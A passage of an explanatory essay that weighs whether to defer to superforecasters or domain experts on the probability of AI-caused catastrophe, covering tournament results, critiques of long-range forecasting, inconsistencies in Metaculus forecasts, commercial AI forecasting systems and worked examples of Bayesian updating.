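People who favour deferring to superforecasters can point out that most predicted catastrophes do not arrive. Zucker accepts this in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, and agrees that expecting things to continue roughly as they were is a reasonable default on most days. How much this history counts against a warning depends on the probability the forecaster gave. If 100 independent catastrophes each had a 2% chance of happening, the chance that none occurred would be 13%. A long list of failed predictions is therefore strong evidence against people who were sure of disaster, but much weaker evidence against those who said 2%.

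Experts on existential risk may also have entered the field because they were already worried. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote the tournament report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual in other ways too. But people can also join a field because they examined the arguments and found them good, so this selection does not show that the experts are wrong.

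Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and disease. This gives some support to the idea that temperament affects the estimates, since expert knowledge of AI would not necessarily make someone more concerned about pathogens. The low estimates may likewise come from a general habit of expecting little to happen.

Skill on ordinary questions is also evidence of judgment. Forecasting well requires weighing conflicting evidence, noticing a question's exact wording and changing one's mind, all of which should help with AI. The risk depends on regulation, economics and international politics as well as machine learning, and no one has a proven record in all these fields. The five AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave catastrophe by 2100 a median chance of 3%, against 12% for all the AI experts. The institute cautions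 that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

### Reasons not to defer

Critics of deference would defer only to people who have a good record in the same field, belong to a profession that reliably weeds out errors, as mathematics does, or make arguments that hold up when others check them. They think superforecasters fail all three tests on AI. The last test is open to bias, because critics who think AI is very dangerous will tend to find reassuring arguments unconvincing.

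The first test is the easiest to check, and superforecasters' results on AI benchmarks were poor. Some of the people most worried about AI have done better on short-range questions about it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a public contest, with 413 entrants, to forecast AI progress in 2025. Three of the project's own staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st. The list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, so it probably makes the group look better than it was. Larsen and Kokotajlo's worst forecasts were for a test of AI research skills, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Their results are evidence that they understand the pace of AI development, but neither their record nor the superforecasters' tests forecasts of catastrophe.

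The tournament's forecasts run for 78 years, and Sempere adds that nobody gets quick feedback on questions decades ahead. He quotes Tetlock as saying in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years out.

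A later study reports a more encouraging score, but without the base rate of the events, we can't tell whether its experts foresaw anything. According to Sempere, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. A constant forecast equal to the base rate would also score 0.07 if the events happened about 7.6% of the time.

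Sempere also thinks forecasters may have adapted to a period of comparatively slow technological change, much as startups adapted to low interest rates. The results also depend on which forecasters the organisers choose. His own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the institute's superforecasters did, so there is no single view to defer to.

Several of his other objections concern the questions:

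- He and a colleague know of at least five different definitions of "human-level" AI, and "existential risk" can mean extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential.
- A forecaster has little reason to predict that AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because a prize would be worth less to them if they were right.
- Announcing a high risk can lead people to reduce it. If a correct forecast of 10% prompts precautions that cut the risk to 1%, the probable result is that nothing happens and the forecaster looks alarmist.
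- Most forecasters are hobbyists who spend a fairly short time on each question, while AI may require long study.

Sempere also suspects that forecasters may not have thought of the scenario that will turn out to be true, in which case weighing the evidence correctly among the scenarios they did consider would not help. His example is the rise of language models, which observers generally failed to foresee. Those observers included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest groups to warn about AI, so the objection applies to worried experts too. Sempere still thinks forecasting compares reasonably well with alternatives such as books and think-tank reports.

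#### Waiting for proof

Zucker objects that "nothing ever happens" fails when there is no good precedent, because people then wait for proof before they act. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox asked whether the new coronavirus would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No." A week later its reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that too little was known to reassure anyone, and that deaths might reach the tens of thousands, a figure that was still far too low.

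Piper later said that she had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine but had been more cautious in print, because she did not want to sound alarmist or go further than public health officials. A published forecast can therefore be lower than what the forecaster believes, even when the forecaster is not trying to win anything. Zucker chose the example knowing how the pandemic turned out, so it shows that the default can fail badly but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

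### Which forecast would we defer to?

Even someone who wanted to defer to forecasters would have trouble finding a forecast to use. Michael Dickens writes in *Is It So Much to Ask?* that he normally believes whatever Metaculus or a prediction market reports, but could find no reliable combined forecast of existential risk. Metaculus put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%, while a set of related questions on the same site implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by then. The two events differ, but it is hard to see how the second could be 40 times as likely as the first.

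Zucker recommends such platforms as the best available source and cites another Metaculus question, on which 269 forecasters gave a 12% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050. That is 40 times the figure for extinction from any cause by 2100. Dickens quotes a forecaster who says some have joked about betting low on such questions, since they won't be scored if everyone is dead.

Surveys of experts have problems too. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could match humans at every task was 2047, but for full automation of human work it was 2116. The researchers also gave a higher probability to human extinction or disempowerment from loss of control of AI than to the same outcomes from AI in any way, which includes loss of control.

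The format of the answer can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in ...") instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower, according to the discussion of the tournament report. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters. Nobody has established how much smaller, so the difference between 0.38% and 3% could partly reflect how people express small probabilities.

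Dickens trusts his own estimates more than any of these forecasts. He gives AI a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, a figure he calls poorly thought out and only weakly endorses. The contradictions he found are a good reason not to rely on the published forecasts, but they do not support 50% in particular.

### AI systems' forecasts about AI

Companies now sell AI systems that answer forecasting questions on demand. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked two of them how likely colds were to become half as common by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

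In explaining its 7% forecast, FutureSearch called halving colds "without transformative AI acceleration" an extraordinarily high bar. It is unclear whether the 7% included the possibility of such an acceleration. The median LEAP expert's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2039. If the 7% left this out, and such AI would raise the chance of halving colds to 50% (an invented figure), the correct forecast would be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 16%. A system that assumes ordinary progress when forecasting colds could make the same assumption when forecasting AI risk, where it would matter far more.

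Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. The answers alarmed him because the movement he belongs to has recently put much of its money and effort into achieving one.

Alexander gives two reasons for doubting the forecasters. First, they have a good record on questions such as who will win the next election, but there is much less evidence about how well they predict long-term, society-wide or very strange events. Second, AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. Alexander admits that his position is awkward, since he expects other people to be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters, yet he rejected the forecasters' answer the first time it challenged his own views.

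His second reason is weaker here than it would be for a question about technology, because whether two governments sign a treaty is partly a matter of geopolitics, the subject where superforecasters have their best records. The question was also narrow, since a treaty that relied on inspectors would not count. A forecaster could give a qualifying treaty a 1% chance and still think some agreement was fairly likely.

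The two systems' agreement adds little reassurance, since both probably rely on similar models and the same news. Their records also could not establish which of them was right. If 2.2% were correct, it would take about 2,400 independent questions of this kind to distinguish it reliably from 1% by Brier score.

The treaty is a response to AI risk, and no developer appears to have published a comparable forecast of AI catastrophe by one of these systems. Such a forecast would be easy to obtain but hard to interpret. The finding that AI has likely matched superforecasters is based on the same kinds of questions as the superforecasters' own records, so it gives no additional reason to trust either on catastrophe. Some design choices would also distort the forecast. For example, AIA Forecaster's correction for hedging sharply shrinks small probabilities.

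### Doubting a low estimate

If we decide that a low forecast is unreliable, we should return to what we would have believed without it. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance before consulting anyone (all the numbers here are invented), and a group of forecasters then tells them the risk is low. Their new estimate should depend on how often the group would give that answer if a catastrophe were coming, and how often if it were not.

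| Type of forecaster | Says "low" if a catastrophe is coming | Says "low" if none is coming | Updated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 25% | 90% | 1.4% |
| Status-quo habit | 90% | 90% | 5% |

A forecaster who says "low" regardless of the evidence gives us no information, so the estimate stays at 5%. It would rise above 5% only if the group were more likely to say "low" when a catastrophe was coming, and a status-quo habit does not cause this. Learning that the group has this habit is a reason to move the estimate from 1.4% back to 5%, but not to raise it to 50%.

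Evidence that forecasters err in a particular direction can justify a higher estimate of the risk. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and faster progress could make a catastrophe more likely. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for their estimates assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Here the term means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The table gives the median estimates of the chance of extinction among people who answered this follow-up survey. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up did not specify a cause.

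| | Original forecast for 2100 | If general AI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| Experts | 2% | 6% |

Judging by their own answers, superforecasters would put the risk at only 1% even if they became certain that general AI was coming by 2070. The experts' estimate would still be six times as high, down from nine times. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen once such AI existed, which neither the Olympiad medal nor the benchmark scores can settle.

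Someone who gives a catastrophe a low probability may still think preventing it is urgent. The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.
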